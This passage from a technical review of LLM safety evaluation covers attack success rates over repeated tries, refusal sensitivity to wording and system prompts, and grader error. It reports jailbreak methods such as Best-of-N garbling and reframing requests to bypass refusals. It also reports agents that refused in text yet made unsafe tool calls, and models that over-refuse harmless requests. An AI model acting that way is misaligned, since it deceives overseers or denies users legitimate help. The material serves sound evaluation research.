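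Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three kinds of attack, two models and two graders. For each of the 12 combinations, they ran 1,000 tries per request to find the true figure, then predicted it from 100 tries. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. Its largest error was about six points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. The shortcut was off by more than 21 points in the same case. SABER was also fairly accurate on shorter lists of requests, with an average error of 2.9 points for 40 requests.

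The researchers also found that single-try results can rank attacks in the wrong order. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first try but overtook it by the 15th. The ranking of two models could also reverse with more tries if one failed rarely on many prompts and the other failed often on a few.

SABER has had little testing on models that resist repeated attempts. In all 12 combinations, at least 72% of the requests had succeeded after 1,000 tries. The basic version also assumes that every request has some chance of succeeding, so its predicted success rate approaches 100% as the number of tries grows.

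Feng and colleagues therefore describe an extension in which a share π of the prompts never fails, so the curve levels off at 1 − π. But 100 refusals in a row look the same whether a prompt never fails or fails once in 10,000 tries, so for a very safe model, the prediction would depend heavily on whether the tester used the extension. The fitted values also apply only to one combination of attack, model, grader and prompt list, so a developer would have to estimate them again for each new model.

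### Choosing which prompts to repeat

Testers can also save money by repeating some prompts more than others. If a model has refused a prompt 50 times in a row, another response will probably add little information. Kher and colleagues use a Bayesian method to choose the next prompt after each response.

For the JailbreakBench test, they begin with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution for each prompt's refusal probability. This favours values close to 0 or 1, since models tend to treat a given prompt consistently. After r refusals in n responses, the distribution becomes Beta(0.5 + r, 0.5 + n − r). The tester then chooses a threshold, such as 0.95, and estimates how many prompts have a refusal probability above it. If gᵢ is the current probability that prompt i is above the threshold, the variance of that count is

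$$\sum_{i} g_i(1-g_i)$$

A prompt that is equally likely to be above or below the threshold contributes 0.25 to the variance, while one that is 99% likely to be above it contributes 0.01. Before each new response, the software calculates how much a refusal or a non-refusal would reduce the variance for each prompt. It weights the two outcomes by their estimated probabilities and picks the prompt with the largest expected reduction. It then uses the response to update that prompt's distribution and repeats the process.

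On JailbreakBench with GPT-4o mini, the method had no significant advantage over equal repetition at a threshold of 0.95. The model refused most of the prompts more than 95% of the time, and confirming this takes many responses. After ten refusals in a row, the probability that a prompt's refusal rate is above 0.8 is 97%, but the probability that it is above 0.95 is 69%. Raising the second probability to 97% would take about 44 consecutive refusals. The method therefore kept returning to the same large group of prompts, much as equal repetition does. At thresholds of 0.8 or lower, it settled most prompts quickly and needed 54% to 84% fewer responses than equal repetition.

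The repeated responses also revealed a weakness that the average had hidden. With 90% probability, the model refused at least one of the 100 harmful prompts less than 2% of the time, so a user who sent that prompt would almost always get an answer. A single run can't distinguish such a prompt from one the model answers only occasionally, because an answer to either counts as one failure. The worst prompt is worth reporting, but a person needs to check it, because it may be a borderline request that the benchmark's designers consider harmful and the developer has decided to allow.

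*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch) describes a related method from UK AISI that stops repeating a test item once its estimate is precise or stable enough. The paper reports that in a typical evaluation, with 200 items and ten planned repeats, the method removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials. The method is more cautious with weak models, for which rare successes matter most. A safety test has the opposite pattern, with rare failures in strong models, so the developer would need to make sure the method doesn't stop too early to find those failures.

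Savings of this size weaken the argument that repeated testing costs too much. But Kher and colleagues' results apply only to the prompts on the list, because their method treats that list as fixed. A developer who wants to know how a model responds to harmful requests in general could spend the money saved on testing new prompts.

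## Whether wording and instructions change the refusal rate

When a model refuses a request, the user can reword it, and the company that deploys the model can revise the system prompt. Either can change the refusal rate, but that is a problem only if the right response has stayed the same.

### Changing a word or a sentence

SORRY-Bench was an early systematic test of wording, with 20 variants of every request. Each variant changes much of the request at once, so it is hard to tell what a model is reacting to. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, changed a single word instead. They took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused and replaced the word that contributed most to the refusal with a synonym that has no harmful associations. An independent grader checked that the meaning had stayed the same.

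Eight open models answered every prompt ten times. The new word lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. The second replacement is a useful control because the prompts were chosen for having drawn refusals, so they would probably draw slightly fewer on a second try even with the same wording.

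These figures are close to a worst case, since the team looked only at refused prompts and replaced the most influential word in each. If a model refuses 10% of the prompts in an over-refusal test, a fall of 28 points on those prompts lowers the rate for the whole test by only 2.8 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety tests should control their vocabulary. This advice seems most important for over-refusal tests, whose designers pick risky-sounding words on purpose. A model could have a higher refusal rate on one such test than on another simply because the first uses blunter words.

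Two models can also have the same over-refusal rate and react very differently to rewording. Anonto and colleagues tested this with about 10,000 harmless prompts, made by writing five paraphrases of each of 2,000 originals. For every prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it accepted, and scored each pair with

$$\mathrm{CS}(a,r) = 0.4\,D(a,r) + 0.1\,P(a,r) + 0.5\,U(a,r)$$

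where a is the accepted prompt and r the refused one. D measures how differently the model represents the words of the two prompts, P how much its predicted probabilities for those words differ, and U the difference in perplexity, which is how surprising the model finds each text. A refusal counts as confused if its average score over the five pairs is at least 0.75, and the confusion rate is the share of refusals that do.

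Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused nearly the same share of the prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%. Mistral 7B's confusion rate was 40.88% (204 confused refusals), while Qwen 3 8B's was 0.40% (2 confused refusals).

The hundredfold gap makes the models look more different than they are. Mistral's average score was 0.737 and Qwen's was 0.670, each with a standard deviation below 0.04. The threshold of 0.75 is therefore just above Mistral's average but more than two standard deviations above Qwen's, so a slightly lower threshold would have produced a much smaller ratio. The score also measures how differently a model processes two similar prompts, which can even come from different originals, and this isn't quite the same as how inconsistently it treats one request.

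A simpler measure would be the flip rate across wordings, which is the share of paraphrase groups in which the model refuses some versions and answers others. It should be compared with the flip rate across repeated runs of the same wording. Suppose a model switches between refusing and answering in 12% of groups when given six wordings once each, and in 8% when given the original wording six times. Most of the changes could then be due to chance, and reporting only the 12% would suggest that wording caused all of them.

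### Changing the system prompt

*RefusalBench* has 141 prompts about computational protein design, in 47 sets of three. The task is the same within each set, but the target changes from a harmless human protein to one from a more dangerous organism, and then to one from a tightly regulated pathogen or a toxin. In May 2026, 19 models were given every prompt five times, all with the same system prompt, which asked them to act as a helpful research assistant and give complete answers. The refusal rate ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

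Every model received the same text, so differences in wording can't explain this range. But a different system prompt might have produced a different ranking, so the researchers reran 36 of the prompts on five models with four other system prompts. Each percentage below comes from 180 responses.

| System prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Amazon Nova Pro | Mistral Large 3 | DeepSeek R1 |
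|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 80.6% | 0% | 0% | 15.0% |
| The model is a senior researcher who uses judgment about dual-use risks | 97.2% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% | 7.8% |
| The user is a credentialed researcher doing approved work | 100% | 87.2% | 0% | 0% | 4.4% |
| The model should decline anything that could plausibly help create harmful agents | 100% | 80.6% | 86.7% | 35.6% | 31.1% |
| Swing across all four | 5.6 points | 6.7 points | 86.7 points | 35.6 points | 26.7 points |
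| Swing without the restrictive prompt | 5.6 points | 6.7 points | 0 points | 0 points | 10.6 points |

The restrictive prompt changes the instructions as well as the wording. It ends with "When in doubt, refuse", so a model that refuses more often is doing what the operator asked. Without that prompt, the refusal rates of the Amazon and Mistral models do not vary, and Anthropic's models are the more sensitive ones. The finding that Anthropic's models are unusually stable therefore depends largely on one instruction that the other models followed.

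A model's refusal rate can also change little because it is already at 0% or 100% for many of the requests. The models from Amazon and Mistral refused nothing under the other three system prompts, even when the target was a regulated pathogen. Anthropic's models refused every request about the two riskier kinds of target under all four prompts, so their refusal rates could change only on the harmless third of the test. Claude Sonnet's refusal rate on that third rose 20 points, from 41.7% to 61.7%, but its average over all three risk levels rose by only 6.7 points.

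Oddly, the highest of those rates came from telling Sonnet that the user was a credentialed researcher. *RefusalBench* treats the increase as real, but the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap, and each rate comes from only 12 different prompts. Anthropic's service also marked most of its refusals in this experiment as filtered content. A filter outside the model might not use the system prompt, which would explain much of the stability. The results therefore describe the service customers used in spring 2026 better than the models themselves, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

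The grader also nearly produced a false finding. The original graders were unavailable, and one of the replacements labelled 58.1% of the responses it graded as non-responsive, including long technical answers. When the researchers counted that label as a refusal, DeepSeek R1 appeared to refuse 93.3% of requests without a system prompt and 77.2% with the restrictive one, which suggested that the restrictive prompt made it less cautious. When they excluded the label, the rates were 15.0% and 31.1%. Testers should therefore check that the grader works equally well under each condition before they attribute a change to the system prompt.

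### Better judgment or more caution

A system prompt could raise the refusal rate by helping the model recognise harmful requests, or just by making it more willing to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make uncertain decisions, separates the two. It pictures the model giving every request a score for how harmful it seems and refusing those above a threshold. The scores of harmful and legitimate requests form two overlapping bell curves. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, and the criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

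$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

H is the refusal rate on harmful requests and F is the over-refusal rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of legitimate ones. Two changes to the system prompt both raise the refusal rate to 95%:

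| Setup | Refusal rate | Over-refusal rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| More cautious | 95% | 18% | 2.56 | −0.36 |
| Better judgment | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |

The more cautious prompt does not make the model better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones. In a test with 500 of each, the model refuses 25 more harmful requests and 40 more legitimate ones. A developer that published only the refusal rate on harmful requests would report the same five-point improvement for both changes.

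Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether system prompts mainly change a model's overall tendency to refuse or its ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. They wrote system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each priority had a vague version, an explicit version and a version that added instructions for uncertain cases. Each version had three wordings, for a total of 72 system prompts. Ten open models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests with each prompt, and three leading commercial models answered a much smaller set.

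The priority in the system prompt mostly changed the criterion (c). All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that prioritized refusing (mean c = 0.302) than under prompts that prioritized answering (mean c = 0.553). For a model with typical discriminability (d′), that difference would raise the refusal rate from about 74% to 81% and the over-refusal rate from about 4% to 7%. Discriminability changed less, rising in some models and falling in others. More detailed instructions had a similar effect. The criterion fell from 0.506 with the vague instructions to 0.363 with the most detailed ones, while the change in d′ from 2.36 to 2.41 was not statistically significant.

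Discriminability differed far more between models than between system prompts. A stricter system prompt mainly trades one kind of error for the other, so a developer that wants fewer errors of both kinds probably has to improve the model itself. The evidence is limited for the commercial models, which included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, because each answered only 28 to 30 requests from XSTest.

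The analysis also counts safe help as a failure to refuse. If a system prompt led a model to offer harmless alternatives instead of flatly declining harmful requests, the model's d′ would fall even though the model was no less safe. Testers can avoid this by using the harmless response rate for H. The labels were also imperfect. When Gupta and Tanwisuth had a human rater check 105 of them, the rater agreed with 72, and most of the disagreements concerned safe help.

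Discriminability (d′) also can't be calculated directly when a model refuses every harmful request, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. A perfect result on 500 harmful requests then contributes 3.09 to d′, but a perfect result on 50 contributes only 2.33. This makes d′ hard to compare across tests of different sizes when rates are near 0% or 100%, so a report should always include the two rates used to calculate it.

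*RefusalBench* uses a simpler measure, Youden's J, which subtracts the refusal rate on harmless targets from the rate on the most dangerous ones. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the most dangerous requests but also 91.5% of the harmless ones, so its J was 0.04. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.79, because it refused 81.7% of the most dangerous requests and 3.0% of the harmless ones. It ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

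J depends on which requests a model ought to refuse. Even the most dangerous targets in the main test come with an ordinary research purpose, so helping isn't clearly wrong. When the researchers instead used 15 openly harmful prompts they had written as the dangerous group, J for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.13 to 0.92. Gemini usually refused the openly harmful requests and helped with the ambiguous ones, so its low score in the main test reflects poor judgment only if a model ought to refuse ambiguous requests too.

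The same reasoning shows that the restrictive system prompt increased over-refusal. With that prompt, 156 of Amazon Nova Pro's 180 responses were refusals, an overall rate of 86.7%. Only 120 of the 180 responses concerned the two riskier kinds of target, so at least 36 of the 60 responses about harmless proteins must have been refusals. The over-refusal rate therefore rose from zero to at least 60%, which the overall rate does not show.

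### Agents that refuse and act anyway

Wording can matter more when a model uses tools. Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, adapted 52 pairs of harmful and legitimate tasks into Korean, which marks politeness and social status more explicitly than English does. Each request had a neutral version and five versions with a fixed opening phrase that made it polite, indirect, authoritative or urgent, or had the user take responsibility for the outcome. Three Qwen3 models received each request three times, with and without access to simulated tools such as file transfer.

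Without tools, none of the models gave an unsafe response under any wording of the request. With tools, they broke safety rules most often when requests were worded urgently. The share of harmful tasks with a violation rose from 0% under neutral wording to 5.8% under urgent wording for the smallest model, from 1.9% to 10.3% for the middle one, and from 5.1% to 15.4% for the largest. In one example, the agent refused in its written reply but made the unsafe tool calls anyway, so a refusal rate based on the written reply would have counted it as a refusal.

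The urgent requests differed in tone and also encouraged the agent to skip procedural checks. The agents also received a label naming the form of each request. In a follow-up experiment, Kim removed the instructions to skip checks and compared the urgent requests with neutral ones of similar length. Urgent requests still led to more violations in all three models, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

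Kim also argues that testing several forms uncovers more unsafe tasks. With the form that exposed the most problems, the largest model broke a rule on 12 of the 52 tasks. Testing three more forms raised the total to 21 but quadrupled the number of attempts. Repeating a single form 12 times might have uncovered some of the same tasks, so a fair comparison would give both approaches the same number of runs.

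The results on legitimate tasks show why an agent's safety score also needs a counterpart to the over-refusal rate. With neutral requests, the smallest model broke no rules but completed only 11.5% of the legitimate tasks. When the user took responsibility, it completed 94.2% of them and broke a rule on 0.6% of the harmful tasks. A safety score based only on neutral requests would have been perfect, but would not have shown how few legitimate tasks the model completed.

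### Which requests are the same

A fair test of rewording needs pairs of prompts that call for the same response. Even then, a model might respond differently because it understood only one version. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*. They wrote abstract and more specific versions of 120 risky requests, leaving out any detail that would help someone carry them out. They first asked each of 25 models to describe what the user wanted, including the action, its object and the goal, then compared responses only where the model had understood both versions.

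In those 2,335 pairs, the more specific version lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points (95% interval 6.8 to 30.8). The drop across all 3,000 pairs was 16.4 points, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the drop. Only 766 pairs met the strictest standard, which required a complete description of both versions, and among them the drop was 6.4 points and no longer statistically significant. The refusal labels add uncertainty because they matched human judgments only 77.3% of the time in a sample weighted towards difficult cases.

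Even if a model understands both versions, the added detail may change what it should do, and so may the stated purpose of a request. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested models on requests to write fallacious arguments about 80 claims. Average refusal rates varied little by claim, from 19.3% to 30.3%. But for personal attacks, the Claude and GPT models refused almost every direct request and almost none with an educational framing. Some of that change could be reasonable, since a teacher may need examples of bad arguments. But if the response is an equally usable attack on a named person, the framing has only bypassed the refusal.

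Researchers have checked whether requests stayed the same in quite different ways:

| Source | What changed | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | One word | An independent grader compared the meanings |
| Anonto and colleagues | The whole sentence | Software required a similarity score of at least 0.60 and screened for harm |
| Kim | An opening phrase | Three native speakers reviewed the requests |
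| Wang and colleagues | The amount of detail | The tested model had to describe the user's goal |
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | The system prompt | The user's message stayed identical |

Software can check thousands of paraphrases for similarity, but the scores partly reflect shared topics and vocabulary. Two prompts can score as highly similar and still differ in the detail that makes one of them harmful, as in XSTest's pairs of safe and unsafe prompts. People are better at noticing such details, though they may disagree about whether a claimed profession or purpose should matter. Even when the user's message is identical, what the operator wants the model to do may differ.

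Evaluators can reasonably treat two versions of a prompt as the same request if a good response to one would also be a good response to the other. Changes in synonyms, spelling or politeness usually meet this standard. Adding an instruction to refuse when in doubt does not. Whether adding a claim to be a doctor or a researcher meets it depends on the developer's policy. The developer should therefore state its policy, and people outside the team that trained the model should classify the variants before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, the developer could dismiss any variant with an embarrassing result as a different request.

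System prompts that change the instructions are still worth testing, as Anthropic does when it compares results with and without its own system prompt. Operators can learn from these tests what a stricter or looser prompt would achieve, but the effects belong in a separate part of the report. In the running example, the ten-point swing combines a seven-point fall under the novel framing, which might be a weakness, with a three-point rise under the developer's system prompt, which the developer may have intended.

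*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends reporting both the size and direction of each change, separately for every safety measure. It also recommends pairing prompts that look like a test with prompts that look like ordinary use, after checking that they mean the same thing. Some safety results shifted by five to six points because of cues that a situation was real or that someone was grading the response.

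Each variant also needs its own over-refusal rate. If the system prompt that raises refusals from 95% to 98% leaves over-refusals at 5%, d′ rises from 3.29 to 3.70, and the model has become better at separating harmful requests from legitimate ones. If over-refusals rise from 5% to 12%, d′ falls to 3.23, and the extra refusals reflect only greater caution.

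## How much of the rate depends on the grader

A small change to the grader's instructions can change a model's harmful rate (the share of its responses that help with a harmful request) a lot, even when the same language model grades the same responses.

### Twelve versions of the same instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang of the University of California, Berkeley, changed only the grader's prompt. Six models each gave one response to each of 400 HarmBench requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every response with 12 different prompts. The prompts asked for either a claim-by-claim check of the response or one overall judgment, with or without giving the grader the role of an experienced safety expert. Each of these four combinations had three wordings. All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables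 the requested behaviour.

| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0% | 4.2% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points |

The swings come from unrounded rates. An ordinary 95% interval for DeepSeek's rate would run from roughly 10% to 17% under the most lenient prompt and from 33% to 42% under the strictest. Neither interval contains the rate found with the other prompt, although both rates come from the same 400 responses.

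Small changes of wording mattered more than the planned differences between the prompts. DeepSeek's harmful rate was 20.3% when the prompt began "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% when it began "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". Few people would guess from the wording that the second prompt is so much stricter. Averaged over the six models, the largest swing among three wordings of one combination was 10.8 points, compared with 13.4 points across all 12 prompts.

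There are reasons to be cautious about some of the figures. GLM-5's swing is 6.4 points in the appendix but 18.6 in the main results, though the two agree closely on the other models. Sonnet was also one of the six models, so it graded its own responses.

GLM-5 was the strictest of the three grader models in Zhang's second experiment, labelling 14.2% of responses harmful on average, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. But GLM-5 received only the third wording of each prompt, which had also tended to be the strictest when Sonnet did all the grading, so the wording alone could explain the difference.

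### Which models change places

A grader that is equally strict with every model would leave their ranking intact. Zhang checked this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

C is the number of pairs of models that appear in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number that appear in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and the mean across the 12 prompts was 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so the rankings from two prompts differed, on average, in the order of slightly less than one pair.

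DeepSeek had the highest harmful rate under every prompt, and MiniMax had the lowest or tied for lowest. The order in the middle varied by prompt. Sonnet looked safer than GLM-5 under nine prompts, GLM-5 looked safer under two, and they tied under one.

Zhang also resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two of the 12 prompts disagreed about which of two models ranked higher. They disagreed about GLM-5 and Sonnet in 83.6% of the resamples, about Kimi and Sonnet in 67.9%, and about GPT-4.1 and Kimi in 55.8%. These percentages are high partly because one dissenting prompt is enough to count as a disagreement. Only DeepSeek's position at the bottom is secure. Zhang calls the models at both ends of the ranking stable, but GPT-4.1 and MiniMax changed places in 51.5% of the resamples.

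### Where the disagreement lies

Most of the sensitivity came from copyright requests. Across the 12 prompts, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points on copyright, compared with 5.4 on misinformation, 4.3 on chemical and biological requests, 3.5 on cybercrime and zero on harassment, where the rate stayed at zero. The average overall rate for the six models varied by about 12 points. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, so they alone could move the overall rate by about ten points.

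The shared definition of harm may be the cause. "Actionable information" describes bomb-making instructions well, but it doesn't help a grader much with a response that paraphrases a protected text. Copyright labels were also the least stable in Larsen's repeated runs.

On chemical and biological requests, the small number of prompts is probably a bigger problem than the grader's instructions. HarmBench has 56 such requests. If a model gives three harmful responses, the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 15%, which is much wider than the 4.3-point swing. (The topic figures combine all six models, so a single model could move more.)

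Different grader models also disagree most on contested topics. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge responses to two kinds of request. Some requests concerned violence, crime and other overt harms, while others asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On whether the English responses were safe, alpha was 0.60 for the overt harms and −0.04 for the advice and decisions.

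In the second group, the graders' labels still matched 74% of the time because most graders labeled nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the responses unsafe, with the explanation that a language model shouldn't give such advice. This is a disagreement about policy, which a developer can settle by writing the policy into the grader's instructions.

Zhang concludes that the disagreement among the 12 prompts shows the test is under-specified but doesn't show which prompt is right. DeepSeek's true harmful rate could be 13%, 37% or something else, and finding out which would require human labels.

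### When people check the labels

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected such labels for adversarial tests. They tested four open models on 100 HarmBench requests, using four attack methods and plain repeated requests. An initial grader flagged responses as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Only 1,437 of the rated responses, or 22%, scored 3 or more, the team's threshold for harmful.

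The researchers tested four other graders on a sample of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The graders' average accuracy was only slightly higher; the paper gives it as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Neither adjusting the graders' thresholds nor averaging their scores solved the problem. On some requests, the graders agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so a panel of graders like AILuminate's also needs to be checked against human labels.

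This result applies to difficult responses, because the first grader had already removed the plain refusals. Suppose a test produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are plain refusals that any grader labels correctly. Of the other 100, 22 are harmful, and the grader correctly labels 55% of the harmful ones and 55% of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, but it flags 12 harmful responses and 35 harmless ones, so the measured harmful rate is 4.7% when the true rate is 2.2%.

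The audit cannot show how many harmful responses the first grader missed, because nobody labelled the responses it had passed. Part of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. The human raters counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful and ignored whether the instructions would work.

Grader error can change which attack looks strongest. Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly garbled versions of a request, gives the grader thousands of chances to wrongly flag a response as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate before correction for grader error and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplied each rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the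 first.

They also released two datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests whose responses were easiest to grade, which raised average accuracy to 70%. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one of the four graders labelled correctly, and developers can use it to test new graders. Because ReliableBench has only 41 requests, a model that refuses 39 of them has a 95% interval from 84% to 99% for its refusal rate. The excluded requests may also include harms that matter.

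### The style of a response

The style of a response can also affect how it is graded. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 responses with human labels, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story. New human labels matched the originals in at least 99% of cases, so the rewriting had rarely changed whether a response was harmful.

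HarmBench's grader missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they read like stories, which raised its false negative rate from 0.12 to 0.36. ShieldGemma, another grader, went from 25 misses to 35, and WildGuard went from 1 to 6. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer but raised more false alarms. Bullet points made little difference or helped slightly.

With only 50 harmful responses, WildGuard's increase could be due to chance, but the increase for HarmBench's grader is large enough to be statistically significant regardless of how the misses overlap.

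A style effect of this size would distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each give harmful responses to 10% of requests, but the first writes them plainly and the second writes them as narratives. If a grader catches 88% of plain harmful responses and 64% of narrative ones, the measured harmful response rates would be 8.8% and 6.4%, ignoring false alarms, and the second model would look safer only because of its style.

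### Correcting for grader error

If testers know how often a grader misses violations and raises false alarms, they can solve the earlier formula for AILuminate's measured violation rate for the true rate, t:

$$t = \frac{\text{observed}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags.

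Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models used as graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Suppose a grader in the running example catches 80% of harmful responses and flags 25 of the 500 responses as harmful, an observed rate of 5%.

| False positive rate | Estimated true harmful rate |
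|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 5.1% |
| 3% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 0% |

The false positive rate matters so much because nearly all the responses are harmless. At a 5% rate, the grader would wrongly flag 25 of 500 harmless responses, which would account for all 25 flags. A rate above 5% would make the estimate negative. This usually happens because the responses used to measure the grader's errors were harder than those in the full test, as in MLCommons's jailbreak test.

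Graders' error rates vary widely in practice. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, seven graders labelled responses to Chinese prompts that the researchers had altered to disguise harmful requests. The graders caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe responses and flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones. One grader, PolyGuard, flagged 69% of the safe responses but only 43% of the unsafe ones, so a flag from it was evidence that a response was safe. Other language models supplied most of the reference labels used to calculate these rates, and experts checked samples.

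An ordinary confidence interval treats every label as correct. It is therefore centred on the wrong value, and it is also too narrow, because testers only have estimates of the two error rates. Suppose people have labelled m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses to measure them. The approximate standard error of the corrected rate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-t)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0}+\frac{t^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}$$

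where p is the observed rate and n the number of test prompts. The first term under the root is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from the limited number of human labels. Dividing by TPR − FPR then widens everything, and a poor grader widens it more.

With 200 harmless and 50 harmful responses labelled, and a grader with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 2.0 points. The ordinary formula gives 0.97. The corrected estimate of 2.6% has an interval from zero to about 6.5%, whereas the uncorrected interval runs from 3.1% to 6.9%. Even with an unlimited number of prompts, the standard error would fall only to 1.5 points, because the false positive rate is estimated from just 200 harmless responses.

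Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that correctly labelled 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, on tests of 1,000 items with 200 human labels. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where the two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals, which include a small-sample adjustment, contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

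### What a human-labelled sample adds

Evaluators could also use the same human labels to estimate the harmful rate without a grader. If people labelled 250 randomly chosen responses and the true rate was 2.6%, the standard error would be 1.0 point, half that of the corrected estimate in the example.

Lee and colleagues show that using a grader often gives a less precise estimate than human labels alone when rates are near 0% or 100%. Their condition for large samples implies that this happens with a grader that is right 97% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses whenever the true harmful rate is below about 3.4%, even if the grader labels an unlimited number of responses. Many safety tests of current models fall in that range, so developers who have a few hundred human labels should report the human-only rate as well.

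A method called prediction-powered inference combines both sources. People label a random sample of the model's responses, and the estimate is

$$\hat t = h + \lambda\,(g_{\text{all}} - g_{\text{sample}})$$

where h is the harmful rate that people find in the sample, and the two g terms are the rates that the grader finds in the whole test and in the same sample. The weight λ is close to 1 for an accurate grader and close to 0 for a useless one. Say that people find 2.5% of 200 responses harmful, while the grader flags 6% of those 200 but only 5% of all 500. The sample seems to contain slightly too many suspicious responses. With a weight of 0.4, the estimate falls from 2.5% to 2.1%.

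When testers choose the weight from the data and have enough labels, this method is at least as precise as human labels alone. With very few labels it can be less precise, so Arawjo's evalstats requires at least 15. At a harmful rate of 2.6%, 15 random responses would probably contain no harmful ones, so a safety test needs far more labels.

Each model needs its own labelled sample. Reusing one grader's error rates for every model takes less labelling, but it assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The uncorrected grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded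 zero. The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did better on Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

The results for narrative responses suggest that a safety grader could also treat two models differently, although they come from biology questions, not safety tests. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a better formula when the grader is as weak as this one.

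Human labels can also support a claim that the harmful rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into the rate the grader would report, then subtracts a margin for uncertainty in the test and the labels. With the error rates in the example, the grader would report a true harmful rate of 5% as 6.9%, and the margin lowers the pass mark to about 4.2%. The developer could claim a true rate below 5% only if the grader flagged at most 20 of the 500 responses, so 25 flags would be too many.

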